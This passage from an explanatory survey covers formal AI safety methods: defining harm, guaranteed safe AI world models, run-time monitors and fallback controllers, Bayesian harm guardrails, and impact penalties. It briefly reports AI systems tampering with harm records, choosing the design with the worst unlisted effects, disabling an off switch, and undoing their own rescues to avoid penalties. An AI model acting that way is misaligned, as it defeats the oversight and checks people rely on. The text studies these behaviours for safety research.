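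Dalrymple and colleagues think general-purpose assistants may need a general definition of harm, but they expect specialised systems to manage with narrower substitutes. For an automated medical research system, the substitute could be a limit on how strongly the molecules it identifies can cause disease. They also warn that harm is a vague concept with disputed edge cases, and that a substitute that tracks harm well in normal use may stop doing so once a system optimizes against it.

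### Properties that suit any program

Some general requirements already work well, but all of them are much narrower than "no harm". The best known is memory safety, which means that a program never uses memory it has no right to use, for example by reading past the end of a list. The compiler for the programming language Rust checks this automatically for most code. Galois uses memory safety as an example of a simple specification that leaves nearly everything else about a program open. For instance, the program that deletes the photographs could still be memory-safe.

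Non-interference protects secrets by requiring that an outsider see the same thing in any two runs of a program that differ only in their secret data. A disk cleaner that sends the owner's tax records to a stranger violates it, because different records would produce a different message. The specification's author only has to mark the owner's files as secret, without thinking of tax records in particular. The rule is often too strict, since a login program has to reveal whether a password was correct, and that depends on the secret. It also misses a password check that leaks letters through its timing, unless "what an outsider sees" includes how long the program takes.

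Any program that moves money between accounts can satisfy a third property, that the total stays the same. Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, tested this on an online-banking service whose code an AI system wrote. A transfer takes an amount f from one account and adds it to another, so the total changes by −f + f = 0. The first version of the program had 106 lines. Adding scheduled and recurring transfers brought it to 265, but the property and its proof stayed the same, because a scheduled transfer is an ordinary transfer that happens later. (Fees or interest would require a different statement. The proof also concerns the specification, and does not show that the code follows it.)

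The study also shows how little such a property covers. The AI system's formal draft named a payer but didn't require the payer to own the account the money came from, so the contract would have permitted theft. The proof couldn't reveal this because moving stolen money between accounts leaves the total unchanged. Farchi found the gap by reading the draft.

These properties succeed because they are defined by things that every relevant program has, whatever its purpose, such as memory addresses, inputs and outputs, or balances. They also forbid things that almost nobody needs. No useful program has to read past the end of a list, so that can be banned outright, whereas a ban on every change to a patient's body would rule out medicine. These properties also don't require anyone to choose a utility function or a default.

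Each property covers an unlimited number of causes, including ones its inventors never imagined, but only one kind of harm. Combining several properties gives stronger protection, though the result is still a list of kinds of harm.

### The omission moves into the model

A general definition of harm leaves the details to the causal model and the utility function, so it seems to escape this limit by referring to no particular kind of trouble. For example, the corrected disk cleaner ran on millions of computers at the same hour and overloaded the hospitals' network. Suppose the model has variables only for the files and free space on one computer, and the utility depends on those. Any other cleaning hour leads to the same files and free space, so no alternative has a better outcome. H2 is not met, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives 0, and both definitions imply that the program harms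 nobody.

The model gives the right verdict only if it connects the cleaning hour to the traffic on the network, and the traffic to the hospitals. An author who builds those connections specially for this artifact has already thought of the harm. The restlessness missing from the drug model is a simpler case of the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a rule against harmful advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed model of the world. Rueß and Burton (2022) argue in *Safe AI* that nobody can fully specify an open environment such as a public road.

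A general definition of harm is still useful because the things people value, such as life, health, property and privacy, make a much shorter list than the ways of losing them, and that list changes more slowly. Someone who had never heard of network congestion would still include patients' lives. If other people have already built a good model of internet traffic for their own purposes, combining it with the definition could reveal a harm that neither author foresaw, which a list of forbidden effects can't do. The approach therefore replaces the problem of listing harms with the problem of modelling causes, which helps to the extent that people are better at modelling than at listing.

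A model can leave out an available action as well as an outcome. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. Its makers assume that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting Bob, who is inside and is injured. Being unhurt is worth 1 to Bob, hitting the fence 0.5 and hitting the car 0. The manufacturer's model contains two actions, hitting the fence and doing nothing. It implies that the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says he would have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the model also includes alerting Bob, and he is right about his driving, then the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows that the disagreement is about whether the model should include this third action, but does not resolve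 it.

People can agree on the model and the utilities and still disagree about whether an act caused harm. In one story from Richens and colleagues, a thief steals one dollar from Bob, which prevents a better thief from stealing two. In another, Bob's captor is about to torture him to death, and a distant onlooker, who has no other way to help, shoots Bob so that he dies without pain. Many people would say that the thief harmed Bob and the onlooker didn't. But the two stories have the same variables, the same equations and the same ranking of outcomes, so a definition that uses only these must classify both acts the same way. Richens and colleagues allow the modeller to count harm along some causal paths and ignore others, but Beckers and colleagues object that, without a principle for choosing the paths, the modeller can choose whichever ones give the desired verdict.

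Another problem is that, under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the time needed to decide whether an action harms someone can grow exponentially with the number of variables in the model. They expect this to matter little because the models will usually be small. But this doesn't help much with unforeseen harms, because a small model is more likely to leave out something relevant, such as the hospitals.

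### Adding up harm to many people

Both definitions measure harm to one person, but an artifact may affect millions. The simplest way to combine the harms is to add them up, but Beckers and colleagues show that this can give unacceptable results. Enough moderate headaches add up to more harm than one early death, which most people refuse to believe. And a policy that does one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000 seems much worse if those 1,000 all belong to one poor minority than if they are chosen at random, though the sum is the same. They propose adding a penalty whenever the average harm to some group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount. But somebody must name the groups in advance, so the specification's author again has a list to complete, and may not think of "patients in hospitals that share a network with home computers".

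The paper also considers adjusting probabilities to match how people feel about risk. In its example, a driverless car has a one in a million chance of a fatal crash on a trip at the speed limit, and half that chance if it drives more slowly. Most buyers want the faster car. Treating such tiny probabilities as zero can reproduce this preference. This is a plausible description of drivers, but it would be dangerous in a certificate. Over ten billion trips, the faster car would cause 5,000 more deaths, but the adjusted calculation would show no difference. The people who approve a widely used artifact need the unadjusted number.

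### Language models as judges

A language model can apply the word "harm" without anyone defining it, and it can draw on a breadth of knowledge that the formal definitions lack. Asked who might suffer from a program, it can use what it has learned about photographs, tips, side effects and network congestion, and it can mention hospitals even if the specification has no term for them. It can also take into account that Americans tip and many Europeans don't.

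Farchi's banking study gives a small example of a model criticising a specification. When asked, in effect, to prove that the total was constant, the AI system first pointed out that the statement added up account names instead of balances, that nobody had said whether balances could go negative, and that "amount of money" had no definition. These points were useful, but they all concerned the wording of a property that a person had already chosen. The AI system left the theft clause out of a draft it wrote itself. Farchi presents this as a case study, not a controlled experiment, and it didn't measure how well a model spots harm.

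If a learned judge defines harm, a verifier can no longer prove that a design is harmless. A specification at level 4 could include the clause "the judge classes this design as harmless". A neural network is a mathematical function, so a verifier can establish how it classes a given design by computing its output. The resulting certificate would be valid, but it would prove only how the judge classed the design. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider a rule that an AI system must never give advice it believes to be harmful, and point out that checking the rule would require a reliable way to extract a system's beliefs.

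One could also measure how often the judge is wrong. If it rejects all of 1,000 harmful designs picked at random from a collection, that is good evidence that it misses fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of the harmful designs in that collection. But people can include a design only if they know it is harmful, so the test measures the judge only on recognised harms. An AI system may also produce designs unlike any in the collection.

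Training has a related problem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even infinite data about human preferences would usually fit many different accounts of what people want, and that the account a system learns is hard to inspect. Suppose a judge learns from examples in which every poisonous alloy contains lead. It may have learned to reject all toxic metals or only lead, since both rules fit the examples equally well. If it learned to reject only lead, it would approve a poisonous alloy containing cadmium instead, and people would discover the mistake only if they noticed the poisoning.

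Using the judge before the proof is more promising than using it inside the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them, and produce cases on which two candidate specifications disagree. People would then decide which clauses to keep. Galois doubts that AI can take over that decision, since it can't determine what people should want. But if a model's output mentions the hospitals' network, the specification's author can add a term for it, and a proof can then cover the clauses that use that term.

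## The case for bounding effects with a world model

A general definition of harm needs a model that connects an artifact to the people it might hurt. Dalrymple and colleagues make this world model one of three parts of their programme, guaranteed safe AI. It describes how an AI system's output affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier proves a bound on the probability that the artifact violates the specification in the model. The AI system can remain a black box, because the proof may concern only its output.

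The formal definition requires the model to cover all future effects "relevant to the safety specification". The model therefore need not describe the whole world, and the detail it needs depends on the specification and the context of use. This makes the task more manageable, but a harm missing from the specification can then be missing from the model too, and the system will still fit the definition.

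One argument for using a world model is that tests alone give weak assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas a deeper theory of engineering later brought failures below 0.4 percent per decade. Test results also apply only while conditions stay the same. A self-driving car may complete a million safe miles, but if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars, that record no longer shows that the car is safe. A model can go out of date in the same way, but its builders have to state what they assume about other drivers.

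### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models in the same way as specifications, this time on a scale from 0 to 5.

- Level 0: There is no model. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the AI system's training data and design.
- Level 1: The model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect.
- Level 2: A machine-learning system generates causal models with probabilities. People can test whether it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature.
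- Level 3: The model consists of causal models with probabilities, and human experts have audited all of them.
- Level 4: The model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: There is no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

A proof at level 5 can't be wrong about the world, because it makes no assumptions about the world. Level 5 suits claims about a program's output, but hardly any claim about people's health is true in every possible world. A single system can use different levels for different parts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest level 5 for a system's sensors, and accept that nobody could be as rigorous about its social surroundings.

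Engineers already build models by hand for the controllers of aircraft and cars. For an artifact that affects an economy or an ecosystem, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machine learning will have to help, for example by having language models write the world model as a readable program. Level 4 would require an immense amount of computing. The specification would also have to keep the system within the range where current physics is known to be accurate.

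### Sound over-approximation

A model can support a proof without being exact. A sound over-approximation allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. If the model allows no dangerous behaviour, then the real system can't show any either.

Suppose an AI designs a controller for a building's hot-water tank. The heater actually warms the water by 1 to 2 degrees a minute, but the engineers aren't sure of the rate, so their model allows anything from 0.5 to 3 degrees. The controller reads the thermometer once a minute and heats for the next minute only if the water is below 70 degrees. In the model the water never reaches 73 degrees, and because the model's range includes the real heating rate, the real water never does either. This limit holds even though the model can't predict the exact temperature at any given moment.

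Because of this caution, the verifier rejects some safe designs. If the limit were 72.5 degrees, the verifier would reject this controller, even though the real water always stays below 72.

People are much harder to predict than water. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model them with nondeterminism, which means listing possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every behaviour listed. For the tank, the model could include residents showering at any time or never, without needing a theory of why they shower.

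A verifier can reach very different answers depending on whether the world model treats a choice as probabilistic or nondeterministic. One suggestion from a hazard analysis of the disk-cleaning program was that each copy should choose its own cleaning time at random. Suppose a million copies each pick one of eight hours and download 1 GB in that hour. If the choices are independent, about 125,000 copies will pick any given hour, and the chance that more than 130,000 pick the same one is negligible. If the model treats the choice as nondeterministic, the verifier has to allow for all the copies picking the same hour. Probabilities are reasonable here because the program makes the choice with a random number generator. But if a copy can download only when its owner switches the computer on, a cautious model has to include the case where every owner does so at nine o'clock, and the proof fails.

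The formal version of guaranteed safe AI handles such mixtures by defining a world model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions. The distributions represent chance, and the set represents what the modeller declines to predict.

### Fallback controllers and monitors

Many specifications have a reach-avoid form, which requires the system to reach a target state without ever entering a forbidden one. For the tank, the requirement could be to heat the water from 20 to 70 degrees within 100 minutes and never exceed 90. The controller meets it, since the water warms by 50 degrees within 100 minutes even at the slowest rate in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, because it then gains nothing by optimizing further.

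Now suppose the owners want a learned controller that saves energy but is too complex to verify. A simple backup controller can keep the tank safe by cutting the power. The learned controller may act for the next minute only if the water is at 87 degrees or less. In that minute it can warm the water to 90 degrees at most, and the backup can still take over at that temperature. The proof covers one minute at a time and assumes nothing about how the learned controller decides what to do.

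A run-time monitor adds protection by comparing the readings with the model. If the water warms by 4 degrees in a minute, the model is wrong, and the monitor hands control to the backup. It does this whatever the cause, even one that nobody listed. However, if the previous reading was 87, the water is already at 91 degrees when the monitor detects the error. The designers therefore need a larger margin, and its size depends on how wrong the model might be.

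The backup can't always be an off switch. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which would be dangerous if its controller stopped working on the road. Their design for the car includes a backup system that has fewer goals and makes weaker assumptions about the car's surroundings.

### How assurance falls over time

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for what a proof is worth when the model may be wrong. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that the system meets the specification in the model, the probability that it does so in the real world is at least

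(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the tank's model makes one step per minute, n is about 10,000 for a week, and an error rate of ε = 0.0001 gives only about 37 percent assurance. For 99 percent assurance over the same week, ε must be about one in a million. The real probability of staying safe may be much higher than the formula's result, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident.

One response is to shorten the period that a certificate covers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes a new verification. With the same error rate, the assurance for 100 steps is 99 percent. But a hundred such periods in a row make 10,000 steps, and the assurance for all of them is again 37 percent. Short periods improve the total assurance only if people learn something between them, for example by using the monitor's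 readings to correct the model.

### A bound from many rival models

The tank's engineers relied on one cautious model. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, instead consider many rival models, which they call theories. Each theory τ starts with a prior probability P(τ), and the data D then raise or lower it according to how well the theory predicted them:

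P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

P(τ | D) is the posterior probability of theory τ given the data D. Harm is a variable H that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, and each theory gives a probability that H = 1 if an AI system takes a certain action in a certain context. One of the theories, τ*, is true, but nobody knows which. The aim is to compute a number that is at least as high as the probability of harm under τ*. A guardrail can then block the action if that number is too high.

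The average probability of harm across all theories could be too low. If ten theories are equally plausible, and the true one predicts certain harm while the other nine predict none, the average is only 10 percent. The highest probability given by any theory would never be too low, but some far-fetched theory will predict disaster from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

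The first bound assumes that the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. It uses the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. Given enough data, this theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one, although the theorem doesn't specify how much data is needed. This holds because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior, so another theory can have a larger product only by predicting more harm. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.6 and predicts a 1 percent chance of harm, for a product of 0.006. Another theory has a posterior of 0.1 and predicts a 30 percent chance, for a product of 0.03. The guardrail uses the 30 percent estimate, which is far too high but errs on the safe side.

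The second bound does not assume that observations are independent, since they rarely are for an AI system whose actions affect what it observes next. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. If α is smaller than δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is kept at every moment, so the highest prediction of harm among the kept theories is at least as high as the true probability.

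Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and we want 95 percent confidence. Then δ is 0.05, and α must be below 0.005. Let α be 0.004, and suppose four theories have the following posteriors.

| Posterior | Predicted chance of harm | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.1% | Yes |
| 0.300 | 1% | Yes |
| 0.097 | 4% | Yes |
| 0.003 | 90% | No, because 0.003 is less than 0.004 × 1 |

The bound is 4 percent. If the true theory's prior were one in a million, α would have to be below 0.00000005. The guardrail would then keep the fourth theory and any other that the data had not made extremely improbable, so it would block far more actions. People also have to choose α without knowing the true theory's prior, since they don't know which theory is true.

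A simulated game showed the effect of this choice. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, but a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very little, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that simply averaged over the theories. The game had 1,024 possible theories with equal priors, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below 1/1,024.

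Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was a 10 percent risk per action. Over the game's 25 rounds, a 10 percent risk per round gives a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion.

Both bounds assume that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. If it isn't on the list, then under the first bound's assumptions about the data, the posterior concentrates on the theories that come closest to predicting the observations. These theories may still underestimate the harm.

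The records of harm are another weak point. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which H = 1 when harm has occurred with one in which H = 1 when the records show harm. The two make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate. If harm occurs and the records don't show it, the data count against the first theory, although it is the correct one. They worry about an AI system tampering with the records, but the same thing would happen if nobody recognised the harm, for example if hospital staff blamed their slow network on old equipment. The paper leaves obtaining data about harm to future work.

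### The dispute over whether anyone can build the model

Most critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Biology has no complete set of rules to prove things from, and a model of a human body would also need detailed data about that body's state. In 2022, simulating one unusually simple cell for twenty minutes was close to the limit of what researchers could do, and a human body has tens of trillions of cells.

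In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects more fundamentally that a world model only moves the problem. Developers no longer have to argue directly that a design is safe, but they have to argue instead that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, would rather they asked directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

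Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer for the assumptions the model contains. Anyone who reads that the heater warms the water by at most 3 degrees a minute can dispute the figure. But a reader can only object to a missing variable after noticing that it is absent, which takes the same kind of search as a hazard analysis.

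They also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that carry out complicated plans reliably. If the world is predictable enough for such plans to work, it should be predictable enough to model. This argument is plausible for deliberate attacks, but accidental harm can happen without anyone predicting it. The disk cleaner can overload a network even if no person or machine could have forecast the traffic.

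The dispute is clearest with DNA. Hatfield-Dodds reads Tegmark and Omohundro as proposing that synthesis machines prove each sequence safe for humans, and says this would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Other critics add that a sequence could cause harm by coding for a virus or by entering a person's own DNA, so a proof might require simulating whole bodies for years.

One reply is that a proof of safety doesn't need an exact simulation. A virus has to enter human cells to infect someone, so a verifier could model how each of the virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus can't infect people. This test over-approximates the danger, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Another reply is that the critics have misread the proposal. A biosafety board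 would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes no others.

Both replies make the proof more feasible by narrowing what it shows. The test for cell entry covers infection by viruses, but a gene that lets a bacterium produce a toxin could pass it. With the list of permitted sequences, the board still has to judge harm, so it must assess each new AI-designed sequence before adding it to the list. Dalrymple and colleagues' paper supports both readings of the proposal. It mentions machines that provably can't make "certain pathogens" as an early application, and elsewhere describes a system that would verify that a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a bound. The machines seem achievable much sooner than the general system.

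Defenders also point out that some proofs cover an unlimited time without simulating anything. A weight of mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k has the energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

where v is its speed and x its distance from the resting point. E never changes, so the weight can never be further than √(2E/k) from that point, however long it moves. Nobody knows of such a simple constraint for a human body or a crowd. The defenders' answer is that engineers choose what to build, so they can choose designs that are easy to verify. As with Barwise's defence of proofs about computers, this helps with the artifact but not with its surroundings.

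In an online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, people disagreed about how much of the surroundings a model has to include. A defender argued that it needs to predict only the variables in the specification. People can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a certain size, for example, without modelling the earth's climate. A critic replied that those few variables may depend on almost anything else, so predicting them could be as hard as predicting the world. Who is right depends on the variable. Whether a program writes outside its folder depends on little more than the program and the operating system, but whether a patient is alive in ten years depends on much more.

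The critic also doubted that caution could make up for ignorance. A model that can't distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown security flaw would have to reject all code.

### Effects outside the model

The same difficulty arises for anything a model leaves out. The model of the hot-water tank includes the water's temperature but not what is dissolved in it. A cautious modeller could add the rest of the world as nondeterministic, so that the model allows anything to happen there. If the specification also forbids harm there, every design fails, even a tank that nobody switches on, because the model allows harm whatever the design does. If the specification leaves out the rest of the world, designs can pass, but anyone who takes the certificate as evidence of safety is assuming that all effects outside the model are harmless.

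Over-approximation doesn't avoid this choice. It requires the model to allow every real behaviour of the variables it contains, and a model of temperature can do that without including lead in the water. The error rate ε doesn't account for the omission either. It measures how often the model leads to a wrong conclusion about the specification, so even with ε = 0, when the proof about temperature is certain, the water could still be poisonous.

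A partial solution is to model how an artifact can affect its surroundings, without listing what it might harm there. The tank can affect the building through its water, its heat and the electricity it draws. If the designers can show that all three are the same as with the old tank, they don't need to know what else is in the building. This could work for replacements and for programs on isolated computers. But most artifacts are useful because they change something outside themselves, and even ordinary interactions can cause harm. A program might send normal requests to other computers, one of which runs old database software that crashes when it receives them in that order. To rule this out, the designers would need a model that includes the code on every computer the program might contact.

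Limiting the designer's freedom also helps a little. If 1,024 designs meet the specification, an untrusted AI system can choose the one whose unlisted effects are worst. Some defenders of guaranteed safe AI would require a second proof, that the proposed design is the only one that meets the specification. The system could then only propose that design or refuse. But a specification that fixes every detail of a new drug is very hard to write, and the only design that meets it may still be harmful.

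A monitor can detect some effects that nobody listed, if they change something it measures. Each copy of the disk cleaner could record how long its downloads take, and stop if they are much slower than the model predicts. This might protect the hospitals' network even if the program's author had never thought of hospitals. But a monitor gives no warning of a harm that is disastrous from the start.

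Slow harms can escape both monitoring and short certificates. Suppose the lining of the tank releases a poison that builds up in the body, and a resident takes in an average of one fifty-thousandth of a harmful dose each hour. The temperature stays normal, so the monitor detects nothing. Each certificate lasts an hour, and one hour's dose is harmless, so even a check on the poison would pass if it started again from zero every time. After 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, the residents fall ill. A model that included the total dose would have revealed the problem before anyone installed the tank, but only if someone had thought of the poison.

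Some slow changes are detectable. If drivers gradually become more aggressive around self-driving cars, the cars' sensors can record it, because a model of driving already includes the behaviour of other drivers. Detection is difficult when both the harm and its early signs involve variables that the model lacks.

### Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI in 2026

The best-known attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped for guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. One part of the programme would build a language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs. A second would use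 machine learning to help experts write the models, and a third would try the gatekeeper in real applications, with energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications listed as possibilities. ARIA planned to award £18 million for the machine-learning part.

In late 2025, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme turned away from its original plan for the machine-learning part and expanded its work on the language and platform. It then shifted its applications towards cybersecurity, and ARIA expects microelectronics to be another early area. Dalrymple, the programme's first leader, has handed it over to Nora Ammann. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, that the aim of the 2024 version was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields.

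The core mission is still to build a mathematical toolkit for assurance. Software and chips are good places to test it because they are close to closed worlds. For the same reason, success there would be weak evidence that a world model could bound the effects of a drug, which was closer to the original ambition for clinical trials.

Bengio's approach continues at LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal. It is developing a system called Scientist AI, which is meant to understand the world without having any preference about what happens in it. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the immediate goal as a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. On 27 July 2026, LawZero announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential to training and evaluating the system's core components at scale.

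LawZero also argues, in a published formal safety case for Scientist AI, that accuracy and safety reinforce each other because an honest predictor is extremely unlikely to deceive anyone. An honest guardrail would be an advantage when an artifact's designer might lie. But an honest predictor can still be mistaken about harm, and Bengio and colleagues' bounds protect against such mistakes only if the true theory is among those the predictor considers.

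## The case for limiting how much a design may change

A bound computed in a world model covers only the harms its specification lists. Some researchers would list no harms and instead penalize an AI system for making large changes to anything outside its task, because most disasters are large changes. Unlike a frame condition, which forbids every unlisted change, a penalty lets the system make a small change if the result is much better.

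*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) illustrates the aim with AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's problem of getting an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. Naiff and Goel also expect people to agree more readily about impact than about value. Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland high-impact, but they would have disagreed about whether it was good. When people disagree about impact, a cautious specification writer can count an act as high-impact if anyone considers it so. An impact limit might therefore avoid the dispute over what "harm" means.

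Almost all of this work concerns agents, systems such as robots that act step by step. Applying it to a design that people build and use requires further inferences, some of which are weakly supported.

### A penalty for making a difference

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose that an AI maximize

U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how much the impact matters. They put a cap on u, so that an AI asked for paperclips can get nearly full marks for a modest number of them, but R has no cap. (A related idea, quantilization, limits how hard a system searches for the best option.)

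The hard part is defining R. Counting the things an action affects doesn't work, because every action affects everything and so would get the same penalty. The online article *low impact* gives the example of twitching a thumb, which very slightly changes the forces on atoms on the other side of the galaxy.

Armstrong and Levinstein's first suggestion is to describe the world coarsely, through a huge number of varied measurements. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. They call this approach "twenty billion questions". Let V be the full list of answers, X the event that someone switches the AI on, and ¬X the event that it stays off. Then

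R = max |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | ¬X)|

where the maximum is over all possible lists of answers v. In words: find the list whose probability changes most when the AI is on, and R is the size of that change. Only predictable changes count. If an AI makes breakfast for a wavering voter and the breakfast happens to swing a close election, its impact is still low, because nobody could have predicted which way the vote would go.

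The measurements don't have to concern anything people value. Few people care about the exact air pressure in Dhaka, but an AI that covered the planet with paperclip factories would probably alter it. This is a good answer to part of the vocabulary argument, because an author can detect a disaster without having a word for it, provided the disaster is big enough to change a measurement on the list.

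The formula needs repair, though, because R is only the largest change in any one list's probability and can be tiny even when the AI's effect is large. Suppose that without the AI the future is equally likely to match any of a million lists, and with the AI any of a million different lists. The two sets of possible futures don't overlap, but each list's probability has changed by only one in a million, so R is one in a million. Adding up the changes instead would give 2, the highest possible total. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other versions of the measure, so the fault is in this formula rather than the whole approach.

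Choosing μ is also difficult. The obvious method is to start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that there may be no setting at which the AI is both useful and safe. A million small reductions might have no effect, and the next one might make the AI dangerous.

### Keeping options open

Later proposals measure impact by what an action makes impossible. The simplest version penalizes the agent if it can no longer return to the baseline, the situation against which it measures change. But an agent that breaks one of a hundred vases has already incurred the full penalty, so it has no reason to spare the rest.

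Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, fix this by considering every situation the agent might want to reach. Let c(s; x) be how easily the agent can get from state s to state x, from 0 for impossible to 1 for already there. If the agent is in state s and the baseline is s′, the relative reachability penalty is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(c(s′; x) − c(s; x), 0)

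where the sum runs over all |S| possible states x. In words: it is the average loss of access, with gains counting as 0.

Suppose a disk can hold the owner's photographs and a cached web page, and each is either present or absent, which gives four states. The owner can delete either item and download the page again, but has no other copy of the photographs. For simplicity, let c be 1 for any state the owner can eventually reach. At the start, all four states are reachable. Deleting the cached page leaves them all reachable, so the penalty is 0. Deleting the photographs makes two of the four unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. The measure protects the photographs because nobody can restore them, and it requires no information about whether anyone values them.

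Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalize the idea from states to goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task and penalizes actions that change how well it could pursue them. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how much of goal i the agent could achieve if it took action a in state s and then did its best, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

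Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

and the agent maximizes its task reward minus λ times this penalty, where λ plays the same part as μ.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 8 and 5 if the agent does nothing, and 9, 8 and 2 after some action. The changes are 1, 0 and 3, which add up to 4. The values for doing nothing add up to 23, so the penalty is 4/23, or about 0.17. Scaling this by λ, which is 0.67 by default in the experiments, subtracts about 0.12 from the agent's reward. The action is worth taking only if it raises the task reward by more than that.

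Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues argue that when a robot breaks a factory's equipment, many goals become harder to achieve, probably including the designers' real goal, which they failed to write down properly.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses. If the action had raised the values to 11, 8 and 8, the penalty would also have been 4/23. Gains count because an agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue nearly any goal, and a penalty that counted only losses would not penalize this.

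### Three baselines

All these measures compare the world with a baseline. Researchers have tried three main baselines, each of which corrects a fault in the previous one but has faults of its own.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, where the agent compares the world now with the world when it began. But the world also changes by itself. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a robot crosses a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the robot takes the dish off the belt to keep the world as it was.

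The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But this baseline creates a new fault, called offsetting. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the inaction world, so the robot keeps being penalized for the deviation while the vase is intact. After collecting its reward, it therefore puts the vase back on the belt.

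Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given what it has already done. It is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing the rescue. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the robot had done nothing at that step. The usual remedy is to simulate and compare two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from that moment on.

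Removing every incentive to offset also removes the incentive for desirable offsetting. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With a stepwise baseline and a simulated future, the robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Lindner and colleagues conclude that no existing baseline permits desirable offsetting while preventing the undesirable kind.

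Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A car that stops steering on a winding road will crash. If the crash is the baseline, then spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty, because the coffee would have spilled anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but somebody has to define that default for each task.

### Experiments in small worlds

The first tests used gridworlds, which are simulated rooms of a few dozen squares, each laid out to test for one type of mistake. Turner and colleagues ran attainable utility preservation on five of them. The full version, with a stepwise baseline and a penalty for gains as well as losses, behaved well in all five, while an agent with no penalty behaved well in two. Each simplified version failed in the expected way. The agent interfered with other activity when the baseline was the starting state, put the vase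 back on the belt when the baseline was inaction, and disabled its off switch when only losses were penalized. In one set of trials, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects.

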